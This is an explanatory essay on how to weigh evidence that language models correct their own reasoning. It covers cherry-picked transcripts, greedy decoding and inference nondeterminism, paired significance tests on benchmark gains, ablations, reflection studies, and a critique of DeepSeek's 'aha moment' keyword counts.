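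Rare but serious failures are a further exception. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in any situation. Testers search as many transcripts as they can for such failures. This is an advantage here, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers will occur about 100 times a day in a product that gives a million answers a day. If a hospital's model changed a correct drug dose to a dangerous one during a self-review, one transcript would be reason enough to stop and investigate. The hospital would still need the failure rate to estimate the risk.

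A single case, or a handful, can also suggest what to study next, which is a large part of the value of case reports in medicine. In June 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control published a report on five young men in Los Angeles with a rare form of pneumonia. Doctors almost never saw it in people with healthy immune systems, so five cases in one city were hard to attribute to chance. The report was the first published account of what became known as AIDS. Researchers needed other evidence to learn how common the disease was and what caused it.

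### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A machine-checked proof is about as strong as a single result can be. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

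In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports running four checks on the proof. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's core checking program accepted every file, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend.

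Hand-picking this result doesn't weaken it, because failed attempts, however many there were, don't make an invalid proof any more likely to pass these checks. The proof therefore shows what Alpöge and Claude achieved together. Alpöge says the human contribution was to guide the work to the right setting, and that Claude then went far beyond what Alpöge had expected. Because the result includes an expert's guidance, it doesn't establish that Claude would have succeeded with a different person or alone.

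It also doesn't show how often such an effort would succeed. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the same problem in an earlier attempt in August 2026. Claude did not, though it improved a related result. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that didn't work, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. One success in two known attempts doesn't imply a 50% success rate, because the human guidance was so different and unsuccessful attempts are less likely to become public.

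Choosing the problem in advance removes one kind of selection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says earlier successes might have come from AI solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test many years earlier, so nobody could have chosen it because the AI had succeeded. To give a self-correction example the same protection, a researcher would have to pick the question before running the model and publish whatever it wrote.

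## Does greedy decoding make an example more trustworthy?

Greedy decoding makes a printed example somewhat more trustworthy because it rules out one way of searching for a good one. With sampling, an author can ask the model the same question many times. If the model corrects itself on that question in 2% of runs, 100 runs give an 87% chance of at least one correction to print. With greedy decoding, every run should produce the same text, so rerunning the question doesn't help.

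Greedy decoding can greatly reduce the chance of finding a rare self-correction, because it gives only one answer per problem. If a model corrects itself in 0.01% of its answers, one greedy pass through the 1,319 GSM8K problems has a 12% chance of containing a correction. With 64 sampled answers per problem, the chance would be over 99.9% if the answers were independent.

Greedy examples should also be easier for other people to check, since anyone with the same model and prompt should get the same transcript. Comparisons between models become cleaner too, because if both puppy answers came from greedy decoding, sampling luck could not explain the difference between them.

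### What the authors can still choose

Authors who use greedy decoding can still search a whole test set and try several prompts and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). At a correction rate of 0.01%, trying four prompts on each of five checkpoints raises the chance of finding an example from 12% to 93%, again assuming independence.

An author also chooses which model to compare against. Suppose two models have the same accuracy on GSM8K but disagree on 4% of the problems. Each model then correctly answers about 26 problems that the other gets wrong, so an author could print a pair of greedy answers that favours either one.

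### One path among many

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each position, so it can miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model has just written a wrong reasoning step. It gives the token "Now" a probability of 0.6 and "Wait" a probability of 0.4, and the rest of the answer can then go five ways.

| What the model writes next | First token | Rest of the answer | Whole continuation |
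|---|---|---|---|
| "Now", then wrong answer A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| "Now", then wrong answer B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| "Now", then wrong answer C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| "Wait", then a proper correction | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| "Wait", then the same error again | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks "Now" and ends in wrong answer A, which has a probability of 24%. It never produces the proper correction, even though that is the most probable continuation, at 36%.

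Greedy decoding can also make a small difference between checkpoints look large when two tokens are nearly tied. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.51 at some point, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling at the model's own probabilities picks it about half the time. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.49 and another token has 0.51, greedy decoding never picks it. Two checkpoints that differed only in this way would behave almost identically under sampling, yet their greedy transcripts could suggest that one corrects itself and the other doesn't.

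Greedy decoding chooses a correction marker with a probability of only 0.3 if every alternative is less probable. The transcript shows which token was most probable at each step, but not by how much, so a paper that includes a greedy transcript could usefully give the correction marker's probability beside it.

### Greedy output can hide an ability

In an early demonstration, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave questions to base models, which had learned only to continue text, without asking them to show their working. Under greedy decoding, the models tended to answer immediately. Wang and Zhou then started a separate response with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily. Some of the ten responses contained step-by-step reasoning.

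For example, Google's PaLM-2 Large was asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. Greedy decoding gave $60. When the response began with the tenth most probable token instead, the model worked through the calculation and reached the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten paths without the answer key, Wang and Zhou measured the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. Paths with written reasoning usually had a much larger gap. They added up the gaps for paths that reached the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2% for PaLM-2 Large and from 9.9% to 25.1% for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

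The same experiments confirm that the greedy path is often not the most probable one. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, PaLM-2 Large's greedy path gave the right answer to 44. The path with the highest total probability among the ten gave the right answer to 37, so the two paths must have differed on at least seven questions.

Ordinary sampling didn't reveal the ability either. Mistral-7B scored 7.5% with sampling at temperature 0.7, below its greedy score, because the first token rarely varied enough. Current reasoning models write out their working by default, so this gap has mostly disappeared. But a greedy transcript without a correction is still weak evidence that the model can't correct itself.

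### Why DeepSeek stopped using it

Greedy decoding works badly for some models that reason at length. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that using it to evaluate such models led to more repetition and significant variability between checkpoints. The company instead sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. It generated between 4 and 64 responses per question, with 64 for AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, and reported the average share that were correct.

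Averaging deals with the near-tie problem. In 64 responses, a marker with a probability of 0.51 would appear about 33 times and one with 0.49 about 31 times, so two nearly identical checkpoints would have similar counts.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. On AIME problems, every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems but only 13% of the easiest.

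One of the loops can look a lot like self-correction if readers see only the first restart. The small model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started the analysis again. It then repeated the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and restarted several times.

Raising the temperature reduced looping, but Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap. The smaller models still produced much longer answers than the model they learned from, which suggests they remained worse at finding the next useful step.

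### The same prompt can give different text

Greedy decoding is repeatable only if the computer calculates exactly the same probabilities each time, and in practice it often doesn't, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Language models add up a huge number of values, and the order depends on the hardware and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the software processes together.

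*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) measured the effect on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model ran greedily in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common number format that keeps two or three significant digits, more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to 500 MATH problems diverged between at least two settings. In FP32, which keeps about seven digits, 2.2% did.

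On AIME, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 settings, but the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 MATH problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

Yuan and colleagues also report word probabilities from two greedy answers to the same question. In the first answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, the two were nearly tied, with "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%.

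*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, shows how widely a much larger model's output can vary under greedy decoding (temperature 0). The researchers asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

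Thinking Machines disputes a common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that the order of addition varies because a GPU's parallel threads finish at unpredictable times. It argues that the main cause is batch size, which changes with the number of other people using the server. When the researchers replaced the relevant calculations with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of these replacements took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the original calculations.

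Batching seems to change a token only when the top two candidates are very close. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's token choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. In a 16-bit format, 62 of 32,640 choices changed, all of them among the 4.3% with the smallest gap between the top two tokens. Running the text alone twice changed nothing, and neither did batching in FP32. At the 16-bit rate, a 500-token answer would have a 61% chance of containing at least one changed token if the changes were independent.

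So greedy decoding protects against selective reruns less than it first appears to. If the correction marker is nearly tied with another token, an author could rerun a "greedy" prompt on a busy server until the marker appeared, perhaps without realising that anything random was involved. A marker that is much more probable than the alternatives should appear in every run.

Different wording doesn't have to mean a different result, though. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models greedily on 6,596 wordings of 902 GSM8K questions, with identical settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results switched between right and wrong, about equally in each direction. On short problems like these, this kind of noise is unlikely to change an average score much, but it can change the exact text of a single transcript.

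Changing the software can have larger effects. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that replacing only the software component for attention, which relates tokens to one another, changed the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Verma also cites a comparison of five programs for running models, in which one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) attributes some of these gaps to default settings rather than rounding. These settings alter the prompt or the choice of tokens, and they include hidden preprocessing in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home.

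The length limit also matters, because a model may be cut off before it can correct a mistake. Verma found that Qwen3-8B reached a 256-token limit on 59.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 0.2% for a 1,024-token limit. Reproducing a greedy transcript therefore requires the software version, hardware, number format, batch size and length limit, as well as the model and the prompt.

### Right once, or right every time?

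Even perfectly repeatable text would show only how the model handles one wording of one question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much that matters for current models. Their benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each question at the provider's default settings and used them to estimate how often a model would answer every variant in a family correctly four times out of four.

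The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, they averaged 86%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some drop is inevitable when one failure in 16 makes the whole family count as wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly, it would have got only about 70% of families right. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

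Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right. Greedy decoding would hide much of the second half, because a question that a model answers correctly in five of six samples will often look solved.

These figures probably overstate how unreliable the models are on easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong during development. They also didn't measure self-correction, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But small changes in a question had a large effect. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants together produced 11 in 324. An author who printed an answer to one of those three would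 probably have shown a model with no apparent difficulty.

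## What do benchmark scores add to a case study?

A case study usually appears beside a table of benchmark scores. The scores show that a trained model answers more questions correctly, and the transcript suggests why. After training on corrections, DeepSeekMath's score on GSM8K rose from 79.30% to 82.49%, and the puppy answer can lead readers to attribute the rise to similar answers.

Benchmark scores cover every question in the test, including the ones the model got wrong, so they supply much of what a hand-picked example lacks. But even if the scores did rise and the transcript is genuine, the corrections may not have caused the rise.

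### How papers combine scores and examples

Yan and colleagues use the simplest arrangement, a table of scores followed by one case. *Deductive Beam Search* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents two cases in which greedy decoding fails and the paper's own method succeeds. In this method, the language model writes ten possible next steps for each of up to five partial solutions. A smaller verifier model scores how well each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and the method keeps the five best partial solutions. On GSM8K, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, from 22.0% to 31.2%.

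In one of the cases, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, which makes 540 metres. Under greedy decoding, Llama-2-7B multiplied 3 by 7 to get 21 sprints, then gave 21 × 60 as 1,320 instead of 1,260. The verifier scored the first step at 0.01 and the second at 0.50, while every step of the successful solution scored at least 0.83. The method is selection, not self-correction, because a second model rejects bad steps before they enter the answer. Still, the printed scores let readers see how the method avoided the error, which the puppy transcript does not.

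Zhu and colleagues also tested the verifier separately by having it rank a reference step against nine steps written by Llama-2-7B. It put the reference step first in 41% of 500 trials, compared with 32% for ChatGPT. This measurement connects the examples to the scores. The score table also includes failures that the two cases leave out. On SingleEq, a set of simple word problems, the method lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 95.1% to 92.8%.

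Other papers count the behaviour itself. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. During training, they used GPT-4o to label responses for four behaviours, including verification (checking an intermediate result) and backtracking (noticing an error and changing the method). They also printed transcripts from before and after training.

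Counts of reasoning behaviours distinguish models whose scores look similar. Mistral-Small-24B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 27.6% to 49.6%, and verification and backtracking went from appearing in almost none of its responses to a set of olympiad problems to appearing in about half. Qwen-2.5-7B's average rose from 40.3% to 55.2%, but its reasoning behaviours were already common at the start and hardly changed. A reader with only a score table and one good transcript for each model would probably have drawn the same conclusion about both.

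Counts depend on the counting method. When Zeng and colleagues searched DeepSeekMath's responses for words such as "wait" and "recheck", they found few at any stage of training. GPT-4o's labels for the same model showed a large rise over training. Zeng and colleagues trust the labels more, because a model can check its work without using any of the listed words. But their prompt told GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which may have led it to overcount.

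One transcript printed as an example of backtracking shows that a model can backtrack without correcting its mistake. In the problem, three consecutive multiples of 3 have an average of a, four consecutive multiples of 4 have an average of a + 27, and the smallest and largest of the seven numbers have an average of 42. The trained DeepSeekMath model set up the right equations and correctly found a = 27, but it then listed the multiples of 4 starting from 16 instead of 48. It averaged the smallest and largest numbers on its list, got 23, noted that this wasn't 42 and wrote "Let's try again". On the second try it averaged 24 and 30, got 27, and accepted the result because it equalled a, although the average was supposed to be 42.

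The model noticed a real inconsistency, but it never found the slip, and it had the right answer before the retry began. A benchmark would mark the response correct and a behaviour count would record backtracking, so together they would look like evidence of a successful correction that never happened. Zeng and colleagues cite this transcript as one that a keyword search would miss, although "try again" is on their keyword list.

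*SRPO* (2025), by the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reports 50.0% on AIME 2024 for a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 47.0% for a DeepSeek model trained from the same base. The team relied on keywords alone to identify "aha responses", counting any response with at least one phrase from a list that includes "but" and "maybe". The share of such responses rose during training. However, responses also grew longer during the mathematical part of the training, and longer responses are more likely to contain a common word at least once. If "but" appeared at random once every 500 words on average, it would appear in about 33% of 200-word responses and 98% of 2,000-word responses.

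### How big are the gains in S3C-Math?

Yan and colleagues trained two versions of each base model, one on MetaMathQA alone and one on the mixture with corrections, and compared them. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in one attempt with greedy decoding. SVAMP is a set of elementary word problems, and Mathematics is a set of computer-generated questions.

| Base model | GSM8K | MATH | SVAMP | Mathematics |
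|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81.12 → 82.94 | 30.58 → 33.14 | 81.40 → 81.80 | 18.27 → 19.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.46 → 75.51 | 24.04 → 25.48 | 77.20 → 78.40 | 17.35 → 16.07 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.55 → 91.66 | 45.70 → 46.22 | 87.40 → 87.70 | 29.08 → 34.17 |
| DeepSeekMath | 79.30 → 82.49 | 38.22 → 41.40 | 80.60 → 82.20 | 25.98 → 28.27 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 84.08 → 84.76 | 51.32 → 51.76 | 85.60 → 87.40 | 42.44 → 39.35 |
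| Qwen2-Math-72B | 88.86 → 88.93 | 54.66 → 55.12 | 87.80 → 89.30 | 45.36 → 46.28 |

On GSM8K, the DeepSeekMath version trained on corrections answered 42 more of the 1,319 questions correctly, and the Llama-3-8B version answered 24 more. To judge whether such gains could be luck, researchers compare them with the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the test contained other questions of the same kind. For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ on separate samples of n questions each,

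standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points in both cases. DeepSeekMath's gain of 3.19 points is 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. Llama-3-8B's gain of 1.82 points is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

However, the formula assumes that the two models answered different questions, and here they answered the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a paired analysis in this case, because the same questions tend to be easy or hard for different models, and comparing the models question by question removes that shared variation. Suppose the new model gets b questions right that the old one gets wrong, and the old one gets c right that the new one gets wrong. The net gain is b − c, and if the two models were equally good, the standard error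 of that gain would be about √(b + c).

If the two DeepSeekMath versions disagree on 100 questions, then b is 71, c is 29, and the gain is 4.2 standard errors. If they disagree on 200, the gain is 3.0 standard errors. It falls to 2.1 only if they disagree on about 400, roughly as many as two unrelated models with these scores would. For Llama-3-8B, the gains at the same three levels of disagreement are 2.4, 1.7 and 1.2 standard errors. Yan and colleagues don't report b and c, so readers can't tell whether the Llama gain on GSM8K is statistically significant.

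The MATH results are stronger because that test has 5,000 problems. Even without pairing, DeepSeekMath's gain there is more than 3 standard errors and Llama-3-8B's is about 2.7. All six models improved on GSM8K, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the new training made no difference and each model was as likely to improve as to get worse. All six also improved on MATH and on SVAMP. Some of the gains are tiny (Qwen2-Math-72B's on GSM8K is a single question), and the paper gives only one score per model and test, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. The scores are still good evidence that the training helped on these three tests, which a single transcript could not provide.

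The scores also show losses that a successful transcript would not. On Mathematics, Mistral-7B fell by 1.28 points and Qwen2-Math-7B by 3.09, which is larger than 18 of the 22 gains in the table. The paper nevertheless describes the improvements as "consistent and stable". The losses were in single greedy answers. When Yan and colleagues instead sampled 32 answers to each question and took the most common one, both models scored very slightly higher than before.

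### What the ablations rule out

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Yan and colleagues ran their ablation on Llama-3-8B, using a simpler version of their data in which the correct step follows the apology with no explanation in between.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA alone | 81.12% | 30.58% |
| MetaMathQA with solutions repeated to match the new mix of questions | 78.54% | 30.92% |
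| MetaMathQA plus whole-answer corrections | 79.98% | 32.22% |
| MetaMathQA plus step corrections, no explanations | 81.65% | 32.32% |
| MetaMathQA plus step corrections with explanations | 82.94% | 33.14% |

Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so the correction data may contain more hard questions, and a model might improve simply by seeing them more often. To test this, Yan and colleagues repeated ordinary solutions until they had 927,000 examples with the same mix of questions as the correction data. Accuracy fell on GSM8K and barely rose on MATH, so neither the mix of questions nor the number of examples explains the gains from the correction data. More varied text still might explain them, because repeated solutions contain nothing new, while each correction adds a wrong step and another attempt.

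In the whole-answer version, each new example contains a complete wrong solution followed by a correction. This version scored 22 questions lower than the step-by-step version on GSM8K, or about 1.1 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, which is modest evidence that correcting each step immediately helps on easy problems. On MATH, it scored only 5 problems lower out of 5,000 and produced nearly all of the same gain, so that gain doesn't seem to depend on the immediate correction that the case study illustrates.

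The explanations mattered more on some tests than on others. For DeepSeekMath, the model in the puppy example, training without explanations produced 38 of the net gain of 42 correct answers on GSM8K. This fits the puppy transcript, in which a faulty explanation came before a correct repair. On Mathematics, all six models did worse than the MetaMathQA baseline when trained without the explanations, and four of the six did better than it when trained with them. It is unclear why the explanations helped there, but they may work partly as extra text about the problem.

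All of these comparisons use final accuracy, so they can show which training data worked better, but not whether the trained models scored higher by correcting more mistakes or by making fewer.

### Different behaviour, same score

A model's final score is the number of problems it got right at first, plus the wrong answers it corrected, minus the right answers it changed to wrong ones. Three hypothetical models that each attempt 1,000 problems could therefore reach the same score in quite different ways.

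| Model | Right first answers | Repaired | Spoiled | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 30 | 12 | 818 |
| B | 818 | 0 | 0 | 818 |
| C | 830 | 10 | 22 | 818 |

Suppose three models get the same benchmark score, but model A benefits from correcting itself, model B never corrects itself, and model C would score higher if it stopped correcting itself. Model C's developers could still choose from ten genuine corrections for a case study.

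Some papers report the repair rate and the damage rate separately. *S²R* (2025), which trains models to check and retry their solutions, calls them the incorrect-to-correct rate and the correct-to-incorrect rate. *REIN* (2026) trains a model to review its draft answer and withhold it when the reasoning seems unreliable. The model repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). This is a net gain of 60 right answers, or 1.9 percentage points, before subtracting any right drafts that the model withheld. A reader given only the gain could not tell that the model left about nine in ten wrong drafts unrepaired.

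Prompting models to review their answers can also do more harm than good. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science benchmark, it improved 233 answers and worsened 342 across five models. When a right answer became wrong, the most common cause (69.6% of cases) was that the model criticised a problem that didn't exist.

Training for self-correction can improve the first answer as well as the repair. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to alternate between complete solutions and checks within one response, stopping when a solution passed the check. Their reinforcement learning rewarded both correct solutions and correct checks. The abstract reports gains of 8.8 points for the 8B model and 11.6 for the 70B model on 500 MATH problems, but it does not separate the effect of better first solutions from that of later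 repairs. On AIME 2024, the reported gains were 3.3 and 6.7 points, or one extra problem for the 8B model and two for the 70B.

### How much do models gain after their first answer?

Kang and colleagues measured the split for eight reasoning models of 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-0528. They collected 3,427 transcripts from each model on five mathematics benchmarks. An LLM judge marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and a separate program checked whether each answer was right. Human reviewers looked at 426 of the judge's selections and accepted 94%.

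Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. They label a reflection confirmatory if a right answer stays right or a wrong answer stays exactly the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. In every model, more than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%.

Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first answer to the final one, depending on the model, while reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. Qwen3-8B gained the most, rising from 81.2% to 84.7%. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped this model as soon as a small detector found a first answer, and its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. The two methods therefore give similar estimates of how much the text after the first answer improved accuracy.

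The figure of less than 2% is the share of all reflections that were corrective, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers a model repaired. A model that confirms a right answer five times adds five reflections to the total, even though it had nothing to repair. On Math500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, Qwen3-8B stated about seven candidate answers per transcript, which makes nearly 3,000 reflections in all. Its accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, a net gain of 26 problems. If each repair took one reflection and the model never replaced a right answer with a wrong one, less than 1% of its reflections were corrective. But only 39 of its first answers were wrong, so it repaired at least two thirds of them.

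| Qwen3-8B on | First answer right | Final answer right | Net reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |

The 67% is probably too high. Reviewers rejected about 6% of the judge's selections, and only 7.8% of first answers on Math500 counted as wrong, so in some apparent corrections the judge may have mislabeled an intermediate result as an answer. The low figures for AIME fit the paper's general conclusion better. On AIME, the model rarely corrected a wrong first answer, although a larger share of its first answers were wrong than on Math500.

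Some models lost accuracy after their first answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B went from 92.8% to 90.7% on AMC, a US competition easier than AIME.

A second study, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), supports the main finding. It used 9,841 human labels of reasoning steps and about 268,000 automatic ones, and found that double-checks after an answer were mostly shallow and rarely led to substantive changes.

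### Training on reflection

Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from transcripts that contain a lot of reflection. They cut off correct transcripts from Qwen3-8B at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting sets of 28 million tokens each.

The gain from longer transcripts came almost entirely from better first answers (3.75 points, against 0.3 from later reflection). The longer transcripts did better even though the equal token budget allowed only about half as many questions. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflection exposes a model to several approaches to the same problem, which would help it solve new problems on the first try.

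The split between first answers and reflection depended on which model had written the transcripts. With transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, first answers contributed 2.65 points and reflection 1.15, so reflection accounted for about 30% of the gain, compared with 7% in the Qwen3-8B experiment. Better first answers accounted for most of the gain in both experiments, but the 30% figure is not a general estimate of how much reflection contributes.

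Kang and colleagues also tested more directly whether training on examples of correction teaches a model to correct itself. For about 6,000 problems, they had one transcript in which Qwen3-8B changed a wrong answer to a right one and another in which it only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of corrective transcripts in the training data from none to all. After training, the chance that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would follow a wrong candidate answer with a right one was 5.0% when none of the transcripts were corrective and 5.3% when all of them were. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chance was 4.1% with none and 3.6% with all.

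Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7B model and 4.6 points in the 32B model, while the gain from reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

These results make it less safe to assume that S3C-Math's gains came from corrections, since a model can train on corrections and score higher without getting better at correcting its answers. But they don't show that this happened in S3C-Math, because the two used different kinds of training examples. S3C-Math's examples interrupt a solution right after a wrong step, while the ones Kang and colleagues used change an answer the model had already reached.

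### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method doesn't count corrections made before the first candidate answer, such as the one Yan and colleagues display. In their puppy example, the model fixed its mistake before it worked out the number of bags, so its first candidate answer was already right. The method would record a correct first answer and no reflection.

Even if every point S3C-Math gained came from corrections like this one, the same method would attribute the whole gain to better first answers. The 3.75 points in the training experiment are ambiguous in the same way, because the models may have learned to avoid mistakes or to fix more of them before reaching an answer.

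In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked at this earlier part of the reasoning. They divided 1,260 transcripts from five models into about 248,000 steps and used Gemini models to label what each step did and which earlier steps it drew on. The questions came from a set of debating topics, AIME and a graduate-level science test. Transcripts averaged 19.1 checks in the middle of the reasoning and 6.1 checks of a final answer.

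Most checks don't change anything, so Lee and colleagues also examined the cases where a model explicitly corrected an earlier step. The corrected steps were more likely to be right than the originals, and the models were more likely to use them in reaching a correct final answer. A study that counts only corrections made after the first answer therefore misses many useful ones. The labels are imperfect, particularly for the links between steps. On hand-annotated transcripts, the automatic links scored 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

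Yan and colleagues could have checked their result with far less work, because their models' corrections include a fixed apology. They could have taken the GSM8K questions that only the new DeepSeekMath version answered correctly and counted how many of its answers contained the apology. If hardly any did, corrections like the one in the puppy answer could explain very little of the gain. If many did, corrections would remain a plausible cause, provided that the apologies followed real mistakes.

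## What happened when researchers counted DeepSeek's "aha moment"?

The best-known transcript of apparent self-correction comes from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded only correct final answers in the right format and did not fine-tune the model on examples of reflection. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

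### A transcript with no visible mistake

*DeepSeek-R1* prints part of an answer by an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1.

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. These steps are all correct. After an ellipsis, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation, squares both sides as before and is about to square a second time when the excerpt ends.

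The equation R1-Zero had reached factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0. Its four real roots add up to 0, but only one of them solves the original equation, because neither square root can be negative. The correct answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. A model that didn't check the roots would answer 0. R1-Zero may have made that mistake in the text replaced by the ellipsis, or it may have made no mistake. The excerpt doesn't include a wrong step, a corrected step or a final answer. The puppy transcript includes all three, so it is stronger evidence of self-correction.

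In its caption, DeepSeek calls the passage "an aha moment for us" as well. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same phrase for a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" during training. That is a claim about many transcripts and needs different evidence. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of the model after peer review and added details about the training data, which bear on where the behaviour came from.

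### What DeepSeek counted

Three experts proposed words that suggest reflection, and DeepSeek merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The number of times these words appeared in the model's output rose 5- to 7-fold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

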